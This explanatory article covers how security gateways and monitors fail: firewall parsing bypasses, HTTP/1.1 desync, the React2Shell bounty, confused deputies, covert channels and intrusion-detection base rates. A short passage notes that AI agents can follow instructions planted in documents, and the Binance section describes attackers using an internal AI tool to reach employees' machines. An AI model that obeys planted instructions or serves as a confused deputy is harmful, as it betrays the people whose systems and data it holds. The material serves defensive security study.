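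The team started with requests containing plain, well-known attacks that all five firewalls blocked. A program then altered the packaging around each attack but not the attack itself. It did this for JSON, XML (another text format), and multipart, which browsers use to upload files.

A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the framework then unpacked the attack intact. If the team had counted everything that passed a firewall, more than half of the altered requests could have been bypasses. Most of the firewalls let through requests they couldn't parse, and many of those were too garbled for any framework to use.

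The team obtained 1,207 bypasses from 373,670 requests, after removing any that combined a working alteration with an unnecessary one. Of these, 557 used JSON, 351 used multipart and 299 used XML. The total counts each pairing of firewall and framework separately, so it overstates the number of distinct techniques. The team sorted the bypasses into 24 classes.

Every framework was vulnerable to at least one bypass. The paper's abstract reports bypasses "across 5 well-known WAFs", but its detailed results show none for Amazon's, so the team bypassed four of the five firewalls. The tests date from 2024. The other vendors acknowledged the findings. Google paid a reward, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set.

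A multipart bypass helps an attacker only if the target site accepts multipart requests. To estimate how many sites do, the team took 100 popular websites with password-reset pages and excluded about half, for reasons such as language or a CAPTCHA. More than two-thirds of the remaining sites used the ordinary encoding for web forms. When the team repackaged those requests as multipart, over 90% of the sites responded as they had to the originals.

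That percentage comes from at most about 50 sites, all chosen for one kind of page, so it is a rough guide to the whole web. It still suggests that many sites accept formats their own pages never send. If the shop's order form doesn't use multipart, its gateway can refuse multipart orders.

### Where one request ends and the next begins

Two parsers can also disagree about how many requests they have received. A gateway often sends many customers' requests to a server over one shared connection. In HTTP/1.1, an old but still common version of the web's main protocol, the requests follow one another with nothing between them, so the server has to work out each request's length from the request itself.

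In *HTTP/1.1 must die*, Kettle counts three ways a request can specify its length. If the gateway uses one and the server uses another, the server may treat the end of an attacker's request as the start of the next user's, which lets the attacker write part of that user's message. The server may also send replies to the wrong users, and PortSwigger's *The Desync Endgame Begins* describes users being logged into other people's accounts.

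Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which sells tools for testing web security and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the affected companies have taken his findings seriously. In 2025 he reported a flaw inside Cloudflare's network that had exposed more than 24 million websites, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours. Another flaw, at the content delivery company Akamai, took more than two months to fix completely. Rewards for the year's findings came to slightly over $350,000.

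Disagreements about message boundaries are worse for gateways than the firewall bypasses Akhavani and colleagues found. A bypass leaves a site about as exposed as it would be without a firewall, but a boundary disagreement usually requires a gateway in front of the server, so adding a gateway can create the vulnerability. PortSwigger considers HTTP/1.1 fairly safe for sites with no such proxy and has seen web application firewalls make otherwise secure systems vulnerable.

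Firewall rules aimed at known attacks can also hide the problem. Kettle found that these rules often block the standard tests for a flaw but miss slight variations on them. A defender who runs the standard tests therefore gets a clean result while the flaw remains.

Some vendors knowingly leave differences in how products read a message unfixed. Kettle reported one between Amazon's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, and Microsoft's web server software. Amazon already knew about it but didn't want to break old clients that send malformed requests, so customers have to switch on stricter handling themselves. Amazon's WAF had withstood every test by Akhavani and colleagues, so a company with one strict product may still have others that are less strict.

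Kettle's remedy is to use HTTP/2 or a later version between the gateway and the server. HTTP/2 has a built-in message length, which leaves almost no ambiguity about where each message begins and ends. Using HTTP/2 only between the browser and the gateway doesn't help, because the gateway then has to translate each request into HTTP/1.1. That adds a fourth version of the length, and the two programs may not use the same one. PortSwigger recommends that operators who can't switch turn on all the gateway's validation and normalisation options and consider opening a new connection to the server for each request, although this may slow the site.

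When Kettle published his paper, several major gateways couldn't use HTTP/2 to reach the servers behind them. One was open-source NGINX, which added the option in version 1.29.4. That version also rejects a non-standard line ending that earlier versions tolerated, a change NGINX describes as a shift "from optimizing for compatibility to optimizing for security".

Operators still have to turn HTTP/2 on. Until March 2026, NGINX opened a new connection to the server for each request by default. It then made reused HTTP/1.1 connections the default because they are faster. An operator who upgrades without changing the settings therefore gets the arrangement that PortSwigger warns against.

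In 2026 Kettle had an AI system search for new flaws. According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), the system read 138 technical specifications, generated 30,000 candidate attacks and tried them on live sites that had authorised testing. It confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems, including some at banks and governments. Specifications are a good starting point because wherever one is vague or offers an option, two programmers may have made different choices.

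After this work, PortSwigger added two recommendations for anyone who still has to use HTTP/1.1 behind a gateway. Both the gateway and the server should accept only an approved list of request methods, the words, such as GET and POST, that begin a request. They should also keep a shorter list of methods that may carry a body. A GET request, which fetches a page, never needs a body, so refusing one does no harm and prevents the gateway and server from interpreting its length differently.

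### A million dollars for ways past one firewall

In December 2025, a flaw called React2Shell tested firewalls against real attackers. The flaw was in how the server software of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, unpacks incoming data. A single request, with no login, could make a vulnerable server run any code the sender chose. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that the React team announced the flaw and released a patch four days after a developer reported it privately. By then, many cloud providers had protections in place.

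One of those providers was Vercel, which hosts websites and maintains Next.js, a framework that relies on the flawed code. It offered $50,000 for each distinct technique that got the attack past its WAF. According to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, 116 researchers submitted 156 reports. Vercel validated 38 of them and paid over $1 million for 20 techniques. The other 18 valid reports presumably repeated techniques that others had found.

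Most reports arrived in the first 24 hours, and a few more sophisticated ones came in slowly after that. Vercel updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours and cut its average response time from two hours to 30 minutes per finding. It turned every validated report into a permanent test, using AI models to help reproduce the attacks.

One of the techniques exploited a difference in how many times the firewall and the server decoded a message. JSON lets a sender write a character as a numeric code, and most firewalls decode such codes before they look for an attack. Two researchers found a way to make the vulnerable server decode the same text repeatedly. A firewall that decoded it three times would then miss an attack encoded four times. Vercel's firewall now keeps decoding until no codes remain.

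Long messages can cause a similar mismatch if a firewall inspects only the beginning and the server reads all of it. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that three-quarters of the requests that triggered its React2Shell rules were under 1 KB, but one was 375 MB. Cloudflare raised a limit in its firewall during the emergency, and a related change caused an outage.

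The firewalls gave site owners time to install the patch. Vercel's firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts on vulnerable sites, including 2.3 million in 24 hours. Cloudflare's rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December. But these totals are a poor measure of danger. Security scanning tools were among the most frequent senders in Cloudflare's data, and the average address sent hundreds of requests an hour, so many of the requests were probably repeated tests for vulnerable sites.

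The bounty gives less reason to trust firewalls. Outsiders found 20 ways past Vercel's rules, even though Vercel knew exactly which attack it had to stop and understood the affected code unusually well. Like any blocklist, the rules also would not have helped against an attacker who found the flaw before defenders did.

Vercel also added a layer of protection inside the running application. The attack relies on a JavaScript feature that turns text into executable code, and the new layer disables that feature while React is building a page. In a trial, Vercel found no legitimate application that used the feature. The layer acts after the application has unpacked the message, so an attack can't get past it by exploiting differences in how the gateway and the application parse the message. Whenever the layer triggers, it logs the event and alerts the security team, so Vercel can tell when an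 attack has passed the firewall.

Based on these logs, Vercel says "with high confidence" that its firewall was highly effective against React2Shell. But Vercel is judging its own product, and it hasn't published how many attacks the logs recorded. The runtime layer now covers 96% of Vercel's traffic, but the company gives no figure for the first days, when researchers were finding most of the bypasses.

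Even a firewall that blocks nearly every attack could let through enough to do serious damage. If it had blocked 6 million attacks and missed 600, it would have stopped 99.99% of them, but without the runtime layer each of the 600 could have taken over a server. CyberScoop reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had counted more than 60 affected organisations by mid-December. CyberScoop doesn't say how many of them had a firewall, so the count doesn't show how well firewalls worked. Vercel and Cloudflare both tell customers that filtering is no substitute for installing the patch.

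### Making the two parsers agree

The gateway can refuse any ambiguous message. For example, the requirement "each appearing once" rules out the charge with two amounts. None of the bypasses that Akhavani and colleagues tested worked against Amazon's firewall, and they take this as evidence that a firewall can prevent them all by parsing strictly according to the standards. This is plausible, but they tested Amazon's firewall only from the outside and couldn't confirm why the bypasses failed.

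Refusing messages can break old clients at the public edge of a system, where the shop can't know what every old browser or phone app will send. Kettle thinks fear of this keeps the industry from validating strictly. Inside the shop the risk is much lower, because the same company writes both the order service and the payment service. If the gateway between them refuses a message, the cause is either an attack or a bug that the shop can fix.

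Normalisation lets the gateway accept more messages. The gateway parses each message and writes only the values it parsed into a new message in one standard form. The charge with two amounts would then contain only one, 6,000, and the payment service would charge the £60 that the gateway had approved. This works only if the gateway forwards the new message. If it checks the new message but forwards the original, the payment service still receives both amounts.

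Akhavani and colleagues built a normaliser for multipart requests, using a strict parser generated from the grammar in the internet standards. The parser stores only the necessary parts of a message, so nothing else reaches the output. The team tried 63 bypasses from all 12 of its multipart classes. The normaliser rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. It also accepted all the valid messages the team had collected from the test suites of three other projects.

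According to the abstract, the tool normalises or blocks every bypass in the paper, but it doesn't handle the 856 that used JSON or XML. The team also chose not to run its mutation program against the normaliser. It reasoned that the firewall would block any other request that got through, because that request wasn't among the bypasses already found. That is true only if the original search found every bypass, which a few hours of automated testing can't establish.

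Rewriting a message also invalidates the code that proves who sent it, so the gateway has to check the original code and attach its own.

The gateway and the receiver could also use the same parser, with the same version and settings. This is easier for a sidecar that serves one component than for a central gateway in front of many. Akhavani and colleagues tested frameworks in five programming languages, and a gateway in front of all of them would need a matching parser for each. The gateway and the receiver would also have the same parser bugs, so a message that crashes the gateway may crash the receiver too.

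Where sharing a parser is impractical, the shop can at least test the two parsers against each other. Sassaman and colleagues recommend giving both the same input and comparing the structures they extract. Any difference is a potential vulnerability. These tests can find disagreements but can't show that none remain, and the shop has to repeat them whenever either parser changes.

A simpler format makes two parsers less likely to read a message differently, but it helps little unless both enforce its grammar. Sassaman and colleagues recommend limiting messages to language classes for which parser equivalence is decidable, and generating the parsers from a grammar. They consider JSON close to ideal for complex data, but it produced more bypasses in the firewall tests than either of the other formats. Two of the five classes of JSON bypass altered the header that identifies the format. The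 other three put characters where the JSON standard doesn't allow them, and some frameworks accepted the result.

The shop could make its charge request simpler still by fixing it at exactly 25 characters: eight digits for the order, eight for the customer, six for the amount in pence and three letters for the currency. The request would have no field names to repeat and no length to state, so the intruder would have nowhere to put a second amount. But to add a field, the shop would have to change the order service, the gateway and the payment service together.

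## What can no gateway tell from messages alone?

Suppose the shop has removed every disagreement between its parsers, so the gateway and the payment service read each message identically. An intruder who controls the order service then sends this:

```
{"action": "refund", "order": "ORD-00048213",
 "customer": 70551, "amount": 6000, "currency": "GBP"}
```

The order exists, customer 70551 paid £60 for it, and nobody has refunded it yet. The order service has permission to request refunds and signed this request with its own key. The customer is the intruder's accomplice and still has the two kettles, but an uncompromised order service would have sent the same message if the customer had returned them.

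A gateway decides using the message, its rules and its records. These are the same whether or not the refund is honest, so the gateway must make the same decision in both cases. A more sophisticated gateway would do no better, because nothing sent over this link shows whether the kettles came back. The shop could supply that information by having the warehouse scanner send the gateway a signed message for each returned parcel. The gateway could then refuse any refund that has no matching return. The intruder would then have to compromise the scanner as well, or have the accomplice send back a parcel containing something other than the kettles.

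### Stolen credentials and confused deputies

An intruder can also send valid messages without capturing the component they appear to come from, because a password, key or token works for anyone who has a copy. In *Why Segmentation Alone Isn't Enough to Stop AI-Enhanced Attacks*, DiCola recommends asking for a second proof of identity before a network connection opens, so that a stolen password is not enough. Administrators can confirm a login on their phones, but the order service sends requests at three in the morning with nobody there to confirm them. The shop can replace the service's key every hour so that a stolen copy soon stops working, but an intruder still inside the service will get each new key too.

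In the confused deputy problem, the intruder has neither the component nor its key. Norman Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's rights.

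The same thing could happen in the shop if a customer asked to see order 48214, which belongs to someone else. If the order service doesn't check who owns the order, it will fetch a stranger's address from the database and show it to the customer. The gateway in front of the database passes thousands of order lookups like this one every day.

Hardy's remedy was to make permission travel with the request. The shop could do this by giving each customer a signed token at login. The order service would attach the token to every database request it made for that customer, and the gateway would release only that customer's records. The request for order 48214 would now fail. An intruder who had captured the order service could still read the addresses of customers currently signed in, but not all forty thousand in one night. However, some jobs, such as printing the morning's delivery labels, run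 when no customer is present and need a broader permission, which an intruder will look for.

AI agents are especially easy to confuse because they may follow instructions planted in a document. An agent that works for many employees may have more access than any one of them.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly through one of the company's own AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the report Binance published five days later. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did. In September they approached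 a second engineer with a fake job offer and got him to download a coding assignment that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through that tool they compromised two more employees' computers. One belonged to the wallet engineer from June, whose new machine held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run separately from one another. Nine days later the attackers logged on to the other employee's computer, used the wallet engineer's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script. The script targeted the service that signs withdrawals from the company's wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP in about four minutes.

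Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains what the attackers asked the AI tool to do, so the tool may or may not have been a confused deputy. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. He described the other steps, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, as classic ones and said that "none of it required a model". On his account, the AI belonged to the victim and the theft was not an AI-driven intrusion.

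The last steps matter most for gateways. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers seem to have submitted withdrawals to a service that held the keys, and the service signed them. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* also points to a compromise of the signing system. A gateway that checked only the credentials on the deployment, or the signatures on the withdrawals, would probably have approved both. This isn't certain, because Binance also mentions an "advanced transaction-authorisation method", which may have left something unusual in the messages.

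An hourly cap on the value of withdrawals could have limited the loss even if every request looked valid, as long as the attackers didn't control the component that enforced it. The cap would also have delayed honest customers whenever many of them wanted their money at once. Binance says it has since rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool's access controls, and strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service.

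### Rules that a monitor can enforce

The shop's gateway misses the false refund because it lacks a fact. A gateway cannot enforce some other rules even when it has a record of every relevant event. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single run of a program and can do nothing except stop it. Safety properties are rules that some bad thing never happens, such as "Never refund more than the customer paid". A run breaks such a rule at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

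The proof relies on the fact that the monitor has to decide from what has happened so far. If it stops one run at a certain point, it must also stop every other run that began in the same way, so it can forbid a run only because of how the run begins. "The shop eventually dispatches every paid order" is not a safety property unless it sets a deadline. Without one, the monitor could never establish that the shop had broken the rule, as with "every charge receives a reply".

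A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can observe the bad event and prevent it, so Schneider's result doesn't mean that monitors can enforce every safety property. "No captured component ever requests a refund" is a safety property, but the gateway can't enforce it because the capture takes place inside the order service, where the gateway can't observe it.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in 2005 that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold back messages and insert its own, as well as stop the run. Suppose the order service must send a dispatch message for the kettles to the warehouse and a charge message to the payment service, in either order, and the shop wants both the dispatch and the charge to happen, or neither. If the dispatch message arrives first, a monitor that can only stop the run must either pass it and risk the charge never following, or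 stop the run and block legitimate orders too.

A monitor with the extra powers holds the dispatch message until the charge arrives, then releases both. If the charge never arrives, the kettles stay in the warehouse. Ligatti and his colleagues called the rules that such monitors can enforce renewal properties. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable if and only if it keeps returning to points where it would have been acceptable to stop. In the shop, these are the points where every dispatch has its charge.

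Holding messages back can deadlock a live system. If the order service waits for the warehouse to confirm the dispatch before it requests the charge, and the gateway waits for the charge before it releases the dispatch, both will wait forever. The gateway could send the order service a false confirmation, but would have to retract it if the charge failed.

### Why one run cannot reveal a leak

The order service holds a secret key, and the shop also wants to enforce a rule that nothing the service sends a customer depends on that key. Suppose the service offers a customer delivery on Tuesday at nine. The message is the same whether the service picked Tuesday because a van will be nearby or because the first digit of the key is a 2, so a gateway can't tell from the message whether the rule was broken.

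To find out, an investigator would have to repeat the run with the same order and vans but a different key. If the offer changed to Wednesday, the key must have influenced it. The rule therefore concerns pairs of runs, and no single run can break it. In a 2010 paper, Michael Clarkson and Schneider developed a general theory of such rules, which they called hyperproperties. A monitor that observes only one run can't enforce this rule exactly, because it has no second run for comparison.

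A gateway can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send anything after it has read a particular file. This rule is a safety property, and it prevents the program from sending out what it read. But it would also stop the order service from answering customers once the service had used its key.

Another approach is to actually do the second run. In 2010 Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens proposed running a program once for each level of secrecy. In the shop, one copy of the order service would have the real key and another would have a dummy. Customers would receive replies only from the copy with the dummy, which can't leak the real key because it never had it. This needs roughly twice the computing power, and the shop has to change how it runs the service, which a gateway on the link can't do by itself.

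It also fails where an answer has to depend on a secret. A login page must respond differently to a right password and a wrong one, so an attacker can rule out one password with each failed guess. Since some influence from the secret is unavoidable, the shop needs to know how much each answer can reveal about it.

### How much a permitted message can carry

Butler Lampson described this problem in 1973 and called it the confinement problem. A customer wants to use someone else's program on private data and be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways in which a program might leak. It could write to a file, hide information in the bill it sends for its services, or make the computer alternately busy and idle while an accomplice measures the load. He called a path like the last one, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel. Many later writers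 also use the term for information hidden in permitted messages, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

A choice between two options carries one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. Suppose the order service can offer delivery in any of 16 half-hour slots on any of the next 64 days. That makes 1,024 permitted values, which is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, so each offer can carry 10 bits. A 256-bit key, a common size for a secret key, therefore needs 26 offers. An accomplice can place 26 orders, write down the delivery times and then cancel the orders. Every reply would be plausible and give a delivery time on the allowlist.

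The gateway could look for an odd pattern in the times, since an honest service would rarely choose a date two months away. This check is statistical, and the intruder can adjust to it. An intruder who used only the 32 earliest slots would get 5 bits from each offer and need 52 orders.

Free text is far worse, because a delivery note can contain any of the 95 printable characters of basic English text. Each character can carry about 6.6 bits, so 39 characters are enough for the whole key. A filter could reject notes that look like gibberish, but a fluent note can also carry information in its choice of words.

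### Shrinking the channel, and the price

Some choices have no legitimate purpose, and the shop loses little by removing them. The five fields of a JSON charge request can appear in 120 different orders with the same meaning. The order alone can carry almost 7 bits per request, so 38 requests could carry the key. Normalisation closes this channel if the gateway always writes the fields in the same order and each number in the same format.

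Delivery times do have a purpose, so restricting them is more disruptive. If the gateway had a copy of the delivery calendar, it could require the earliest free slot. The order service would then have no choice of times for an intruder to exploit, but it could no longer group deliveries by street to save fuel. Or customers could pick their own times, and the service would only accept or refuse. An intruder could still use each answer to send one bit, so sending the key would take 256 requests instead of 26.

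The timing of messages also carries information. If a message may or may not leave each second, an observer gets up to one bit per second, even when encryption hides the contents. The gateway can close this channel by sending one message every second and filling the gaps with dummies. A shop that normally sends 3 messages a second but needs 50 at its busiest would have to send 50 all the time, and 94% of them would normally be dummies. A lower rate would save capacity, but real messages would queue at busy times. Dummies work only if the observer can't tell them from real messages, so they don't help against a recipient who can open them.

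Lampson recognised that closing every channel might cost too much and suggested limiting the channels' capacity instead. As with volume caps, a limit that protects a large secret may not protect a small one. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers treated channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, but at one bit per second a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes.

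A one-way link into a secret network, such as a diode, removes the return path. But the sender then gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it may have to send everything several times in case some is lost. Even a simple "received" could leak information, because a program on the secret side could encode it by varying the delay before each confirmation. In 1993, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed a compromise device called the Pump. It stores each incoming message and sends the confirmation itself, after a random delay based on the receiver's average speed. The sender can still adjust to a slow receiver, and much less information leaks through the timing. The shop can't use a one-way link between the order service and the payment service, because a customer has to know whether the payment succeeded.

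### Fewer permissions and fewer choices

Since a gateway can't judge the intention behind a permitted message, the shop has to limit what permitted messages can do, starting with the permissions themselves. Segal complained that Binance's deployment permission was too broad, and a token that could deploy only approved containers would have been less useful to a thief. If the order service needs a key only to sign requests, the shop can also keep that key in a separate signing service. An intruder in the order service could still get harmful requests signed, as the Binance thieves apparently did, but couldn't take the key and use it later.

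The refund request allows many more different messages than the shop needs. If it follows the same limits as a charge request, its order number, customer number and amount allow about 2 × 10²¹ different messages, or roughly 71 bits per request. An intruder could therefore use four requests to send a 256-bit key to an accomplice who can read them. But the order number already determines the customer and the amount, and the payment service can look both up. Removing those two fields stops an intruder from altering the amount and limits each request to less than 27 bits.

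If the gateway also requires a returned parcel, and 40 parcels came back today, the order service can choose among only 40 orders. That choice carries a little over 5 bits for the first request and less for each one after it. The shop might as well let the warehouse system request the refund as soon as it scans the parcel. Staff would have to approve refunds for parcels lost in the post, which would take more time. But the order service would no longer need permission to request refunds, and the gateway could refuse the £60 refund for the kettles simply because the order service had requested it.

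## How well can a monitor spot an intruder in permitted traffic?

An order service that an intruder has taken over can still read addresses and request charges, even with its permissions cut to the minimum. To catch the intruder, the shop needs a monitor that detects patterns such as forty thousand address reads in one night. The monitor will raise some false alerts because uncompromised components sometimes behave oddly, and it will miss some intruders, since careful ones often keep their activity normal.

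### Signatures, sequence rules and learned models

A signature is a pattern from a known attack, like those on a WAF's blocklist. Signatures are quick to check, and the defender knows from each alert which attack to look for. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that a more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also flags more harmless messages. When Lincoln Laboratory tested several signature detectors for DARPA, detection rates were much lower for attacks that were new to the detectors.

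A sequence rule describes how components should behave over time. An engineer at the shop might write, "In any hour, the order service should read at most 50 more addresses than it receives orders." This rule catches a bulk theft of addresses however the intruder got in. Staff who reprint a day's delivery labels will also break it, so someone has to look into each alert. Each rule also covers only behaviour that somebody thought to write down.

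Some monitors learn from past records what normal traffic looks like, then score new traffic by how far it departs from that. Axelsson calls this anomaly detection. It can flag a new kind of attack, or a misuse of legitimate privileges that would be hard to describe in a rule. But if an intruder is already active during the learning period, the model may treat the intruder's traffic as normal. Other learned detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of both attacks and normal traffic, so they tend to do best on attacks that resemble those examples.

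### A learned detector for calls between services

For *Can Graph-Based Microservice Performance Detection Be Used for Microservice Intrusion Detection?*, Ma (2026) built a test shop with six services, including order and payment services, and ran 50 trials with five kinds of attack, including request floods, password guessing and simulated data theft.

Ma's detector classifies one customer request at a time. Its input is a graph of which services called one another to answer the request, plus 25 numbers for each service. Sixteen of these summarise the words in the service's log, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere, and nine measure the service's performance around the time of the request. For an order that passes through the front end, the order service and the payment service, the detector would receive a graph with three points and two links, plus 75 numbers.

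A neural network then combines each service's numbers with those of the services linked to it. It does this twice, so information from the payment service can reach the front end through the order service. Finally, it averages the results and computes one score for normal traffic and one for each kind of attack.

The detector classified 96.2% of the test requests correctly, but it labelled about 5% of the normal ones as attacks. Ma calls the result optimistic because dividing the requests at random put requests from the same trials in both the training and test sets. To check, Ma ran a shorter training twice, once with a random division and once with whole trials held back for the test. Macro F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are right and averages this over the classes, was 0.911 with the random division and 0.777 with whole trials held back.

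Most errors on the held-out trials were password guesses that the detector mistook for ordinary logins. One wrong password looks much the same whether an intruder or a forgetful customer types it. A hand-written rule that counts failed logins would probably have done better.

A random forest, a simpler learning method that ignored the graph, scored 0.980 on the held-back trials. The graph alone scored 0.405, so detection relied mostly on the logs and performance figures. The trials may understate the graph's value, because all of Ma's attackers were outsiders using the shop's public functions. An intruder inside the front end might connect directly to the database, which would add a link to the graph that legitimate orders never produce.

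Ma's detector picks the class with the highest score. Many other detectors give each request a single suspicion score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The operator can base this threshold on how many false alerts staff have time to investigate. If they can investigate 20 a day, the operator runs the detector on several days of traffic believed to be harmless and finds the score that only 20 requests a day exceed. The operator then replays known attacks to see how many score above that threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless requests.

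### The base-rate problem

Suppose the shop handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 20 of them are malicious. Its monitor detects 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only 2% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the shop needs more than ten people working full time to check them all.

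The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem:

```
                                  D × B
share of alerts that are real = -------------------------
                                  D × B  +  F × (1 − B)

D   detection rate          0.99
F   false-positive rate     0.001
B   base rate               0.00002   (20 in 1,000,000)
```

Harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Catching every malicious request would barely help, because it would add only one real alert every five days. To make half the alerts real, the shop has to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.002%, or one harmless request in 50,000.

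Axelsson reached similar numbers for a small computer installation with a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would be correct. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be correct even if the detector caught every intrusion.

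He thought people would stop responding to a system that was usually wrong. The evidence came from workplaces such as power stations and paper mills, where operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Nobody had tested this on security staff. When he compared his requirement with published results, the anomaly detectors' false-positive rates were at least ten times too high, while the best signature detector came close to meeting it. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

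### Raising the share of real alerts

The shop can group requests into visits before judging them. Suppose the million requests belong to 50,000 visits of 20 requests each, and all 20 malicious requests come from one visit. A detector that judges whole visits with the same 0.1% false-positive rate raises about 50 false alerts and one real alert a day. The share of real alerts is still 2%, but one person can check all 51 alerts in about four hours.

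Grouping also supplies more evidence for each decision. The shop could keep the detector that judges single requests but alert the staff only when the detector flags at least three requests in one visit. If the detector's mistakes were independent, three would fall in the same harmless visit about once in 18 days, and the malicious visit would almost certainly trigger an alert. But real mistakes tend to cluster. For example, every request from a school ordering 20 kettles may look strange. A patient intruder will also spread the work over many visits.

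A second signal has a similar effect. If two detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same harmless request about once a day. They will still both flag more than 19 of the 20 malicious ones, so about 95% of the requests flagged by both will be malicious. This requires detectors that use different evidence, because two models trained on the same traffic will often make the same mistakes.

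One signal can also catch attacks that another misses. *FlowSH* (2026) describes a detector that matches records of network traffic with logs from the computers that received it. When the researchers attacked a test application with a scanning tool, the firewall ModSecurity missed 109 of 901 malicious inputs. FlowSH detected 77 of the 109 by their similarity to other attacks from the same tool. An intruder with different tools might leave less familiar traces. Raising an alert when either detector fires also combines their false positives, while requiring both to agree removes most of them.

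Where possible, the shop should watch narrow links with regular traffic. Customers can type almost anything into the front end, but the payment service receives only a few kinds of message. If it gets 40 refund requests a day, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises a false alert about once every 25 days. The shop could therefore set a far more sensitive threshold on this link than at the front end.

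When traffic is regular enough, software can turn it into fixed rules. *WAPP* (2026) presents a system that learns allowlist rules for a web application firewall from live traffic. Given the same trusted traffic, an ordinary statistical method produced rules that blocked attacks about as well as a language model's rules did, without the cost of running the model. In six of seven cases, its rules also blocked any field that the application doesn't normally use. The filter can enforce these rules with certainty, which leaves fewer uncertain cases for the monitor. The system must learn from trustworthy traffic, or the rules will permit whatever an intruder was doing at the time.

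### From the laboratory to a real network

Anomaly detection was a popular research subject for years, yet few organisations relied on it. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that machine learning had succeeded in other fields but not in this one because it is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only what normal traffic looks like and has to treat everything else as suspicious.

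Mistakes are also more serious in intrusion detection. A bad book recommendation does a shop little harm, but a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can ruin a company. Real traffic varies much more than newcomers expect, even from hour to hour, and contains many strange but harmless messages. When a detector finds something unusual, the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. They advised researchers to choose a narrow task, define the threat clearly, and find out why their detector produces its results.

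Testing monitors is difficult because organisations seldom share real traffic, which contains private data. Researchers have depended on a few public datasets, and many of these are faulty. *ST-GAT* (2026) lists repeated records, unrealistic proportions of attacks and a lack of encrypted traffic in KDD Cup 1999 and its revision, NSL-KDD. CIC-IDS2017, a simulated week of office traffic, was meant to be better, but *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that users found duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels in it. Researchers have since published repaired versions of CIC-IDS2017. Two other common datasets, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, also have documented problems with duplicated or overlapping data, according to *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026).

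Faults in the datasets can make a detector look better than it is. If copies of the same record appear in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by memorising them. If the attacks happened at different times from the normal traffic, it can learn to tell the two apart by their timing. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes this timing problem in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor. It also cites Flood and colleagues, who found six recurring design problems across seven popular datasets and linked them to poor results in real operations.

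Even clean data may contain very few of the attacks that matter most. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed duplicates and contradictory labels from the corrected CIC-IDS2017, leaving about 1.7 million records. Only 104 were web attacks, and 36 were infiltration, the category closest to an intruder already inside the network. The experiments excluded infiltration. Each test used 32 web attacks, so one extra miss lowers the detection rate by about three percentage points.

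Newer datasets for AI agents have similar problems. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a test of their own detector, CASCADE, which inspects text on its way to an agent. Nearly two-thirds of the 5,000 test messages were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone showed whether the message was an attack. Putting the same texts into wrappers cut the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised the detection rate from 86% to 98%.

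### AI models as inspectors

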